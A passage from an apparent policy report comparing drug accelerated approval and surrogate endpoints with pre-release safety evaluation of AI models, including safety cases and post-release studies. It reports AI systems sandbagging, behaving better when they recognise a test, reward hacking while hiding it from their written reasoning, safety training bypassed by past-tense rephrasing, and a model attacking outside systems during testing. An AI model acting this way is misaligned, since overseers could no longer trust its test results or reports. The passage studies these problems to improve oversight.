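Weak enforcement more than doubles the loss in the second case, even though the product is the same. A regulator that cannot get studies finished or bad products removed should therefore demand more evidence at the start. Something similar happened with breast cancer drugs. In Naci and colleagues' data, uses with a survival benefit spent an average of 16 months in provisional status, while those without one spent 36, so most of the early access was to drugs that did not lengthen life.

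In the third case, better enforcement would not justify release. Even with a punctual study and quick removal, the total loss would still be 401. The irreversible loss alone accounts for 300 of that, which is more than the entire gain. L is an expected loss, so a value of 1,000 could mean a certain loss of 1,000 or a 1% chance of losing 100,000.

The rule also implies that short studies should be finished before release. Postponing one gains little, because removing a bad product takes just as long however short the study was. With the figures in the first case, any study that takes less than about three months should be finished before release. In the second case, the threshold is about 28 months. Many evaluations of AI models take days or weeks, so postponing them until after release saves users very little waiting.

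The value of p is the hardest to settle, and it depends on what counts as good. In Naci and colleagues' sample, the FDA had ruled on 67 of the 90 uses and converted 51 of them (76%) to regular approval. Trials had given a clear answer about survival for 57 uses and showed a benefit in 27 of them (47%). Setting p at 76% would justify early release in both cases without an irreversible loss, while 47% would justify it in neither. Because B and H are invented here, this comparison can't establish whether cancer drugs should be released early, but it does show how much a company gains if it may choose its own definition of success.

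Restricting a release to fewer people, as Eichler's proposal would, improves the balance of benefits and harms when it selects the people with most to gain or keeps out those who would cause the harm. If it cuts the benefits and harms by the same proportion, both are smaller but the decision about whether to release is the same.

The rule simplifies by treating products as either good or bad and assuming that the study gives the right answer. It also assumes that the study can still go ahead after release, which was one of Claxton's main concerns.

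### Sorting AI harms

Three properties of a harm largely determine which term of the rule it affects. If people cannot see the harm, nobody starts to investigate and D grows. If they cannot attribute it to a particular model, the developer can dispute the finding and R grows. If they cannot reverse it, it belongs in L. The table applies these properties to several kinds of AI harm.

| Harm | Visible? | Attributable? | Reversible? | Can proof follow release? |
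|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot misstates a shop's refund policy | Yes, once a customer complains | Yes, from the conversation record | Yes, by correction and payment | Yes |
| Long use gradually weakens people's own skills | Poorly, without a comparison group | Poorly | Partly | Yes, if a proper study is under way |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Perhaps only after an attack | Often not | No | No |
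| A model with public weights proves dangerous | Varies | Harder once others have modified it | No, because copies remain | Only for harms that would be tolerable permanently |
| A model attacks outside systems during internal testing | Yes, if the victim or developer detects it | Usually, after investigation | Partly | The question comes too late |

The chatbot fault is the easy case because the harm per customer is small and the company can identify the cause from the complaint and change the system the same day. Requiring proof before release would delay a useful product to prevent mistakes that are easily corrected. The gradual loss of skills is harder, but it may be the best candidate for provisional release. A laboratory test lasting a few weeks could not detect it, and a few years of exposure would probably not do irreparable damage. But individual users would be unlikely to notice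 and report it, so incident reports cannot replace a planned study.

Help toward a biological weapon meets none of the conditions for release before proof. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but cannot take back what a user has already learned. Deployment would also provide almost no evidence of safety, because these attacks are so rare that a year without one would be likely even if the model were dangerous. The FDA's exclusion of drugs whose confirmatory trials are infeasible fits this case well. If no acceptable study after release could show whether the model is dangerous, the developer has to find out beforehand or keep the capability from the public.

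Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run or modify it. Once a developer publishes them, no regulator can recall every copy, so R has no end and the release cannot really be provisional. The developer could instead offer the model through its own service first, study it there, and publish the weights after answering the important questions. This would keep the decision reversible while it remained uncertain, but it would delay the outside research that open weights allow.

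The rule covers only the decision to release a model, so it does not address harm that occurs before then, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing. Requiring proof before release might even make such incidents more likely, because developers would have to run more tests of the same kind. Protection against this harm has to begin with how developers train and test their models, including how well they isolate them.

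One model can raise several of these questions at once, and a regulator could treat each separately, much as drug regulators approve a medicine for particular uses. A developer might have to settle the weapons question before release and then have three years to report on the effects of long-term use. The equivalent of a serious condition with unmet need would be a substantial benefit that existing models do not provide, together with an uncertainty that only real use can resolve. The possible harm would also have to be detectable in time and reversible, and a feasible study would have to be ready.

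### Learning from deployment, or approval first

OpenAI has long argued for learning through gradual release. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it said that laboratory work cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so learning from real use is a critical part of making later systems safe. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) added that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to understand what is happening and adapt. If a developer released nothing until it had a far more powerful system, society would face a larger change with no practice in handling it.

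The first argument does well under the rule when the model is hosted and its faults are visible and repairable. The developer can withdraw or change the model within hours, so R is tiny compared with the months or years a drug withdrawal can take. But "learning from use" does not by itself involve a specific question or a deadline for answering it, and without these D can grow indefinitely. The developer also estimates its own p.

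The rule applies to one release at a time, so it leaves out the benefit described in the argument about adaptation. A release that does more harm than good on its own may still be worthwhile if it prepares people for a more dangerous successor. This works only if the lessons arrive before the successor and still apply to it. A three-year study of a model that its developer replaces after six months would describe a product that hardly anyone uses. OpenAI accepted in 2023 that the balance could shift, for example if deployment empowered malicious actors, which in the rule would mean that L had become too large, and that it would then change its plans for continuous deployment.

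Those who support requiring approval before release start from that possibility. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) describes the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster of 1937. An American company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people. Nobody tested it for toxicity until people began dying. The case fits the rule because the test would have been quick and the harm was irreversible. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

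Salvador's proposal for AI draws mainly on how the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft types. A developer would need authorisation before training any model above a computing-power threshold. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could deploy the model only after it passed, and would have continuing duties afterwards. Since the controls start before training, they could also cover harms like the Hugging Face break-in.

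In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, emphasised how much information the FDA's system makes companies produce, in addition to any unsafe products it stops. Without such information, a regulator applying the rule has to take the developer's word for p, H and L.

Salvador concedes that requiring approval before release faces serious obstacles. Regulators would need a complete list of what makes a model ready for deployment, and reliable experiments to test each item. Developers might use an unapproved model internally, and a threshold based on computing power might cover safe models too. The lack of reliable experiments is the most damaging obstacle, because without them T has no known end.

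A longer wait for proof also strengthens the case for early release. If proof took ten years instead of three, the gain from early release in the table would rise to 840, while the harm in the worst case would rise only to 718. Release would then be the better choice despite the irreversible loss. The case for requiring approval first is therefore strongest when the tests are quick or the possible loss is far larger than the 1,000 in the example, as it would be in a pandemic. Most faults in a chatbot would not justify a long wait or a ban.

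### Doubts about fit, and the cost of delay

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, question whether drug-style approval suits frontier models. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse permission based on the results. The two support each other. Companies test more, and follow the regulator's methods more closely, because they need its consent. A company that plans to release more products has a further reason to behave well, since it will need approval again.

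The system depends on conditions that medicine mostly meets. A drug is an identifiable molecule with an identifiable sponsor. Researchers know many of the ways drugs cause harm, such as liver damage, and have statistical methods for measuring them. Companies also cannot easily develop a medicine or run trials in secret, partly because so many doctors, hospitals and insurers are involved.

Frontier AI meets these conditions less well. A developer may update a model repeatedly, and other companies may adapt it or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear what the regulator has approved. Harm can spread from one system or person to others, and several companies may share responsibility for it. Carpenter and Ezell also point to Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can attach sensible probabilities to the outcomes.

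Under Knightian uncertainty, a regulator cannot reliably estimate p or the expected value of L, and the rule needs both. The regulator can still use the rule to work out how large a loss would change the decision. In the second case in the table, an irreversible loss of only 120 would be enough. If informed people cannot agree that the possible loss is below that level, the case for early release is weak, even though nobody has calculated the true risk.

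The other difficulties count against provisional release as much as against approval before release. A confirmatory study of a model that keeps changing is no easier to interpret than a test before release, and shared responsibility makes removal slower. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval works best in an industry with few firms, which may favour regulation here because only a small number of companies can afford to train frontier models. They recommend experimenting with other rules and improving the tests before anyone copies the FDA, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible.

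The remaining argument is that people die because of delay, and the best evidence for it comes from medicine. Patterson and colleagues cite an FDA estimate that accelerated approval brought cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years earlier. Some of the patients who gained years of life would otherwise have died while regulators waited for certainty, and nobody would have recorded those deaths as a result of the delay. Releasing an AI model earlier could save lives in the same way if the model improved diagnosis or sped up the search for treatments. A fair comparison has to count these people, and the rule does so through p × B × T.

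The argument for early release is weaker when the new model replaces one that people can already use. B is then only the improvement over the existing model, just as a new drug's benefit is its advantage over the current treatment. If B fell from 10 to 2 in the example, the gain from early release would drop from 252 to 50, and waiting would be better even if the study finished on time and removal was quick. Some benefits also don't require a public release. A hospital could use a diagnostic model under supervision while the developer determined whether the same model would help members of the public build weapons. The patients with the most to gain would not have to wait, and the delay would mainly affect less important uses.

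## Choosing the evidence required before release

Any decision to release a product before it is proven good depends on an estimate of p, the chance that it is good. For a drug on the accelerated pathway, that estimate comes mainly from the surrogate endpoint. If the surrogate predicts patients' outcomes badly, the estimate is little better than a guess, even if the company ran its trial perfectly.

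### Why correlation is not enough

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then gave about 1,500 of these patients either a placebo or one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 in a placebo group of almost the same size, so the drugs had increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular beats.

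A surrogate endpoint can mislead even when the drug does no harm. The figures below come from a hypothetical cancer trial in which 20% of tumours shrink under standard treatment and 50% shrink under a new drug.

| | Tumour shrinks | Alive at two years if it shrank | Alive at two years if it did not | Alive at two years overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 20% | 60% | 40% | 44% |
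| New drug, if shrinkage lengthens life | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| New drug, if shrinkage is only a sign of milder disease | 50% | 48% | 40% | 44% |

In the last row, the drug shrinks tumours in an extra 30% of patients but leaves their chance of survival at 40%. Another 20% had milder disease, and their tumours would have shrunk without the drug. Because of this second group, patients whose tumours shrank still live longer on average than the others, although the drug has saved nobody. A regulator who sees only the scans cannot tell this drug from the one that works.

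In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed four criteria for a surrogate that could replace the clinical endpoint:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the clinical outcome.
- The surrogate is associated with the outcome.
- Once the surrogate result is known, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because the treatment's whole effect has to pass through the surrogate. In the last row of the table, a patient whose tumour shrank on the new treatment has a 48% chance of being alive at two years, compared with 60% for a similar patient on standard treatment. Shrinkage fails this criterion because the treatment also affects survival in ways that shrinkage doesn't capture.

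Researchers can check these criteria only in a trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Such a trial may still be too small to detect an effect that bypasses the surrogate, and a result for one drug may not hold for the next. Statisticians therefore compare many trials. For each trial, they calculate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, and plot the pair as a point. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome well. This relationship is called trial-level correlation, and it can be weak even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated among individual patients.

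The plot also shows the smallest change in the surrogate that would predict any benefit. But the line is based on the treatments in the plot, and a drug that works in a new way may not follow it.

Even in cancer, where surrogates are better established, a drug that improves one often isn't shown to help patients live longer or better. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2013 and 2017 because they lengthened progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the disease getting worse. Of the drugs that the agency later converted to regular approval, a third had not improved overall survival or quality of life. Some may have helped more than the trials could detect, because patients in the control group often switched to the new drug when their cancer progressed, which narrowed the difference in survival.

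### What "reasonably likely" demands

A regulator considering the first drug for a disease has no earlier trials to compare. The FDA's regulation lets it rely on other evidence, including population studies, results with other treatments and the biology of the disease. The case for relying on a surrogate is strongest when the surrogate measures a step in how the disease causes harm and the drug changes that measure a great deal.

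Approval of the first HIV drugs on the pathway relied on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. These counts were an imperfect guide to survival. In the Concorde trial of the early 1990s, patients who started zidovudine early had higher counts than those who waited, but they did not live longer.

Laboratories then learned to measure viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Researchers pooled trials covering more than 5,000 patients and found that treatments that lowered viral load also lowered the risk of illness and death. The FDA came to accept 24 weeks of viral load results for accelerated approval and 48 weeks for traditional approval. A surrogate can therefore be plausible at first and be validated later, if someone collects data on patient outcomes.

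The early evidence for imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, was strong because the trials measured something close to the cause of the disease and found a large effect. In this leukaemia, a genetic fault produces an abnormal enzyme that drives the disease. Imatinib blocks the enzyme, and in many of the trial patients the cells carrying the fault became rare or disappeared.

The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed likewise thought a drug was more likely to succeed if it had a large effect on the surrogate and if its maker had worked with the FDA early to build the case for that surrogate. Their warning signs included a small effect and the use of the pathway as a "salvage option" after a drug had fallen short of full approval. Exondys 51 is an example of the first, and Aduhelm of the second.

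### Exondys 51

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Patients make little or no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Exondys 51 (eteplirsen), from Sarepta Therapeutics, makes cells skip a section of the faulty genetic instructions so that they can produce a shortened form of the protein. The surrogate was the amount of dystrophin in patients' muscles.

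The idea came from Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease in which patients naturally produce a shortened dystrophin that partly works. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, these patients' dystrophin levels typically range from 10% to 50% of normal. Other research suggested that patients would need at least 15%, but key FDA staff thought a level of at least 10% would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

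In the trials, Exondys 51 produced less than 1% of the normal level of the muscle protein dystrophin, and there was no evidence that it helped patients walk farther in six minutes. The main trial had only 12 boys. The FDA's advisers voted narrowly against accelerated approval, and its reviewers objected. Janet Woodcock, who headed the agency's drug centre, overruled them, and the FDA approved the drug in September 2016.

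Her decision had some merit, because the boys had a fatal disease and few options, nobody knew exactly how much dystrophin was enough, and a little might be better than none. But the evidence from Becker patients was weak support for a treatment effect even at dystrophin levels of 10%, and it barely applied at less than 1%. Becker patients have a different disease, and they have had their shortened dystrophin since birth, whereas the drug adds it to muscle that is already damaged.

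Sarepta did not produce the confirmatory data on time and still sells the drug. Later trials of two related products found no significant benefit. Dystrophin may still be a useful surrogate at higher levels, but the FDA was wrong to accept an increase far smaller than the one that made the surrogate plausible. Without a minimum, almost any increase could count as success. If the FDA had set the minimum at 10% before seeing the results, it would have had to explain why it was accepting less.

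### Aduhelm

Aduhelm removes amyloid plaques, the clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials that measured patients' memory and daily functioning, and stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. In a later analysis with more data, patients on the higher dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, while the other trial showed no benefit.

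In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA then moved the application to the accelerated pathway and approved the drug in June 2021 because it cleared plaque. The agency had not asked the committee about approval on that basis.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe the central objection, which is that accelerated approval is meant for cases where clinical evidence is not yet available, but here Biogen had already gathered that evidence and the advisers had found it inadequate. A surrogate predicts the clinical outcome, so a regulator needs a good reason to rely on it after two trials have measured the outcome itself.

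The FDA had a partial answer, because Biogen had stopped the trials early and the clinical results were inconclusive rather than negative. Later evidence also supported the amyloid theory. Lecanemab, another drug that clears plaque, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 patients and received full approval in 2023. But several earlier drugs had lowered amyloid without helping patients, so in 2021 the surrogate's record was poor. Medicare was unconvinced and paid for Aduhelm only within approved studies, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

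Changing the measure late is sometimes reasonable. Elamipretide is a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that damages the heart and affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The randomised part of its trial was negative, and the FDA refused full approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the agency then suggested knee muscle strength as a surrogate and granted accelerated approval in September 2025. With so few patients, a large trial of clinical outcomes was never likely. The late switch still weakens the evidence, because someone who chooses a measure after seeing the data can choose one that happens to look good.

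A 2025 review by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, found similar problems in three of the 24 accelerated approvals it sampled. The FDA granted all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. For two of them, it had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. Two of the three drugs have since left the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late. These cases suggest that a reviewer's dissent and an unplanned analysis are useful warnings, but they are too small a share of the sample to suggest that the FDA routinely stretches its standard.

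The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to its accelerated approval council for advice. The FDA disagreed and had not carried out the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026. On endpoints, the agency has relied more on early discussion. Al-Faruque (2024) reports in *Accelerated approval* that the agency's draft guidance encourages companies to consult it about new surrogate endpoints and trial designs early in development, when neither side knows which measure will make the drug look best.

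### Why evidence of benefit reveals little about harm

A scan that measures plaque doesn't measure a drug's other effects, including harmful ones. In the Aduhelm trials, 41% of patients on the approved dose had signs of swelling or bleeding in the brain, compared with 10% of those on placebo. Many had no symptoms, but some cases were serious.

A clinical endpoint such as survival reflects both a drug's benefits and its harms. Kaltenboeck and colleagues give the example of bevacizumab (Avastin), which at first delayed the progression of breast cancer but did not help patients live longer, partly because more of them died from the treatment.

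Side effects also tend to appear sooner than proof of benefit, especially when the benefit is modest. Doctors may then know that a drug is more toxic than expected without knowing whether its benefit justifies the toxicity. An independent board can stop a trial for this reason, but it does not monitor patients who get the drug on prescription.

AI developers report many surrogates for benefit, such as scores on coding or medical questions. A high score suggests that a model will be useful, but the same ability may make it more dangerous. For example, a model that helps defenders find flaws in software can also help attackers. Reviewers therefore need separate measures of harm, probably a different one for each kind. Testing whether a model refuses to help with weapons doesn't show whether long-term use will weaken people's skills.

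### AI tests as surrogates for harm

Developers mostly use four kinds of evidence to judge whether a model will cause harm. Each depends on an assumption about what happens after release.

| Evidence | What it provides | What must hold for it to predict harm in use |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Whether the model can do a dangerous task | The testers get the model's best performance, and the task resembles the real one |
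| Red-teaming | How easily testers can make the model misbehave on purpose | The testers' methods cover those that attackers will use |
| Behaviour test | How often the model misbehaves in chosen situations | The situations resemble real use, and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
| Safety case | An argument that combines such results with facts about safeguards | The results are sound and the reasoning connects them to the conclusion |

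An over-optimistic surrogate for a drug usually means that patients take something useless, while an over-optimistic safety test for a model may mean that a dangerous product reaches millions of people. Testers can therefore make a capability test err towards caution by switching off the safeguards, giving the model tools and expert help, and seeing whether it can complete a dangerous task. If it still fails, the risk is probably low. If it succeeds, the model may still be safe to release, but the developer has to show that the safeguards will hold.

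This reasoning fails if the model performs below its real ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have observed such underperformance, known as sandbagging, in experiments. It can also fail when users later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

Prentice's last criterion is useful here too. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and its refusal rate on a test rises from 90% to 99%. Harm in use should fall if the training taught the model to recognise dangerous requests in general, but may hardly change if the model only learned to recognise the test's wording. Two models with the same score may therefore do different amounts of harm, depending on how their developers trained them. This is a practical worry, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers have got past safety training by rephrasing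 harmful requests in the past tense.

### How well tests predict behaviour in use

The same report describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world performance. It finds that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how a model will behave, and cites error-prone models that scored about as well as more reliable ones. Some of their faults appeared only in deployment.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a safety test. The test must include enough cases to detect a difference that matters, which becomes very hard for rare harms. Its inputs must represent the conditions of use. The result must also generalise beyond the particular prompts, so that a pass shows a safety property and not just that the system has learned to pass the test. The paper compares these conditions with clinical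 research, where investigators calculate in advance how many patients a trial needs.

Red-teaming deliberately violates the condition that test inputs be representative. Testers pick the hardest cases they can devise, so a 5% failure rate among their prompts does not mean that 5% of real conversations will go wrong. A successful attack is good evidence that a weakness exists, but measuring how often that weakness appears in use requires a different test.

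*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes estimating how often an unreleased model will misbehave by testing it on a representative sample of conversations from existing products. Developers can also use the test to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the paper concludes that such simulations can support risk assessment before release. This is probably the best available approach to common faults, but the sample only shows what people did with earlier models. If a new model can do something its predecessors could not, people will make requests that are not in the old records. The sample may also miss rare attacks.

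A developer planning a provisional release can also publish the rate of a fault it predicts before release, then compare it with the rate that monitoring finds afterwards. Each release adds one point to a plot of predictions against results, like the plots statisticians use for drug surrogates. If the tests predicted large improvements in eight releases and real use showed them in seven, a reviewer would have reason to trust the next prediction. If predictions and results were unrelated, the test would deserve little weight, however sophisticated it was.

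Developers release models often enough to build a record of how well a pre-release test predicts ordinary faults after release. They would have to keep the test the same for several releases, or at least run the old version of the test alongside the new one, and report failed predictions too.

Biological attacks are too rare for such a record, so the evidence has to rest on causes and on measures closer to the outcome. A randomised trial could give some volunteers access to the model and others only ordinary internet tools, then compare how well the two groups perform harmless laboratory steps that resemble the dangerous ones. The results would still be a surrogate, but a more informative one than scores on a biology quiz.

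### Models that recognise tests

Researchers often don't tell patients in a drug trial whether they are receiving the drug or a placebo, because knowing could change how the patients feel. An AI model's test results can mislead in a similar way if the model recognises the test and behaves better during it. A simulated deployment reduces this risk by making the test look like ordinary use, but cannot rule it out.

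The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to check whether safety evaluations are realistic. Beam's developers counted how often the model said it was being tested, both during safety evaluations and in real traffic. A high rate in the evaluations would suggest that they were contrived and might not predict real behaviour. The developers expected a higher rate in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules, since recognising the trick may help the model resist it.

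The developers also caution that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A low rate of mentions is therefore only weak support for a test, though a high rate is still a reason to distrust it.

A measure based on what a model writes can become unreliable. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking is when a model earns credit for a task in a way its developer did not intend, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the code.

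Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was hacking much less. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the features of its solutions track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

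At the start of the run, the reasoning was a good measure because it revealed almost nine in ten hacks. It became a worse one, probably because the training penalty applied to the reasoning directly. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacks were about as frequent at the end as at the start. Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the example cannot show how common the problem is. It does show that a strong correlation measured before training may not hold afterwards.

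Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An outside assessor could also hold tests that the developer never sees, though these lose some of their value once developers have trained on similar material.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use. Operators in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. An AI company might argue that its model lacks the abilities needed to deceive its developers, and cite a series of capability tests that the model failed. A reviewer can then see which claim each test supports and what would follow if the test were wrong.

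The argument for release can only be as strong as the measures it relies on. If the model deliberately failed the capability tests, the whole argument fails, however many tests there were. Adding ten tests that share a weakness does not help much, but adding one piece of evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation might.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each more capable generation of models may behave in new ways.

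Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November 2026, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by the company's staff, and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the policy. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests it for failures such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of its employees' coding work to see how the model would have behaved. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

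The staged approach has advantages over a single test before launch because staff use is a limited form of deployment, and OpenAI reviews the alerts from it before releasing the model more widely. But staff are not typical users, and their use provides little evidence about attempts to build weapons. The model can also reach the internet and the company's source code at this stage, so some harms could occur before the evidence from staff use is available.

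OpenAI also judges its own evidence. An internal advisory group may review its decisions, a board committee oversees them, and outsiders test the most capable models, but none of these checks is equivalent to a regulator's approval. The FDA could refuse to approve a drug if the company's surrogate endpoint was unconvincing, although it chose not to refuse Exondys 51.

### Questions for a reviewer

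A reviewer should ask a developer the following questions about each measure it offers as evidence of safety. If the developer has no good answer, the reviewer should ask for better evidence or limit the release to uses where an error would do little damage.

- Which harm does the measure predict, and how would that harm come about? A general safety score is too vague to check.
- When earlier models improved on this measure, did the harm in real use fall as well? A correlation across models is weaker evidence, since better-funded developers may do well on both.
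- What result would have counted as a failure, and when did the developer write that down?
- Did the developer choose or change the measure after seeing results? If so, what did the original measure show?
- Is there more direct evidence, such as staff use or experience with a similar model, and does it agree?
- Did the developer train the model on this test, on similar material or on the signals that the test reads?
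- Could the model have recognised the test or deliberately underperformed, and what evidence is there besides its own written reasoning?
- Do the test conditions match the planned release, including the tools, the safeguards and the people who will have access?
- If the measure is wrong, is it more likely to overstate the danger or to understate it?
- Did any of the developer's own staff or outside testers disagree with the conclusion, and can the reviewer read their reasons?
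- What does the developer predict that monitoring will find after release, and what result would show that the prediction was wrong?

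## Designing the study that follows release

The study that follows early approval has to answer the question that the surrogate endpoint left open. If a drug was approved because it shrank tumours, measuring shrinkage in more patients would not do that. The wording of the requirement matters because a company has to do only what the regulator wrote down, and it can meet a loosely worded requirement with evidence that doesn't resolve the original doubt.

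### What a confirmatory obligation has to specify

European law states the duty in general terms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006), a company with a conditional authorisation must complete studies already in progress, or conduct new ones, to confirm the balance of risk and benefit. The EMA works out the details drug by drug. Marcal (2023), in *Conditional Marketing Authorisation*, a presentation by an EMA official, gives a real example without naming the drug. The main evidence for approval was one early trial in which every patient received the drug, and the company then owed two sets of results:

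- longer follow-up of patients in that trial, about 116 who had received no earlier treatment and 136 who had
- a randomised phase 3 trial comparing the drug with standard care as a first treatment

The longer follow-up could show how long the drug kept working and whether side effects appeared late. It could not show whether patients did better than they would have on another treatment, because nobody in the trial received one. The randomised trial could show this, but only for patients receiving their first treatment. For patients who had already tried other drugs, the case for the drug would still depend partly on inference.

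Marcal reports that 52% of the studies the EMA required for conditional authorisations between 2006 and 2016 were randomised, while 36% had a single group of patients. Only 31% had the same main endpoint as the studies that supported approval.

Anyone drafting an obligation has to fix the question, the endpoint, the comparison group, the size, the milestones and the due date. Size is easy to get wrong. In a survival trial, the precision of the result depends on how many patients die, not on how many enrol. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation is:

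- Deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A drug that cuts the death rate by a quarter has an HR of 0.75, so the trial needs about 380 deaths. A drug that halves the rate needs only about 65. If an obligation specified 600 patients and a date but no number of deaths, the company could deliver the trial on time with too few deaths to reach a conclusion.

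Milestones let the regulator spot problems with a trial before its due date. According to the FDA's *Project Confirm*, the company and the agency agree at approval on when the trial will finish and when the final report is due. The FDA may also set enrolment targets and a deadline for the final protocol, the document that fixes how the trial will run. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research wants companies' 180-day progress reports to include recruitment rates and the share of patients who stay in the trial. Those figures would be more useful than a statement that the trial is "ongoing".

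Some deadlines will still move. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) found changes to 27 of 69 European obligations. Marcal adds that very few of them greatly altered the scope or extended the deadline by more than a year, and that some followed good news. When patients live longer than expected, a trial takes longer to reach its target number of deaths.

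### When a trial counts as under way

Before the 2022 reform, some American companies had not finished a protocol or enrolled a single patient more than a year after approval, as Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* recounts. Congress responded by letting the FDA require a trial to be "underway" before approval, but did not define the word. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) proposes a test with three conditions:

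- The trial has a target completion date that fits a diligent and timely effort.
- The company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time.
- Enrolment has begun.

A credible completion date for the study depends on how fast the disease progresses, what other treatments patients can choose, and how long the outcomes take to appear. The FDA judges progress by the rate of recruitment and the number of hospitals taking part. The company should propose benchmarks before it applies. If it misses one, the FDA will consider its explanation and its plan to catch up before deciding whether to approve the drug.

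Only enrolment in the part of the trial that tests the drug's benefit counts, not enrolment in a preliminary safety phase. The FDA may require full enrolment before approval if recruiting afterwards looks especially difficult. It may waive the enrolment requirement for some rare diseases, or when a trial has to wait for an event such as an outbreak.

Two earlier decisions show how much discretion the FDA has in judging whether a confirmatory trial is "underway". *When is a Confirmatory Trial "Underway"* (Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine, 2025) describes how the agency turned down Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab in March 2024 because of the state of its confirmatory trials, in which the company had started only a safety phase. A month earlier, the agency had approved Amtagvi, a cell therapy for melanoma, although its maker had randomised five of a planned 670 patients in the month before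 approval and opened 10 of 120 sites.

Amtagvi would have met the enrolment condition with five patients, but that is poor evidence that a company can find 665 more. The FDA must therefore rely mainly on the second condition, which is the least precise. Consumer and academic groups have told the FDA that the criteria are too vague, according to Pink Sheet's *Confirmatory Trials*.

Tobolowsky and colleagues, lawyers who advise drug companies, worry that a company may have to prepare an expensive confirmatory trial before it knows whether early approval is available. The FDA wants to agree on the trial soon after the mid-stage trials, when it and the company may still disagree about whether the surrogate endpoint is acceptable. This would be a burden, especially for a small firm, but the alternative is to leave patients with the risk that the trial never starts.

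The test does not appear to be final. The FDA still marked it as a draft, "not for implementation", in May 2026, and the FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* listed it as a draft in mid-2026. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* shows no final version up to 20 October, although that list omits some cancer guidance. Even final guidance would not bind the FDA, whose power to require a trial comes from the law, which already applies.

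### Why trials start before approval

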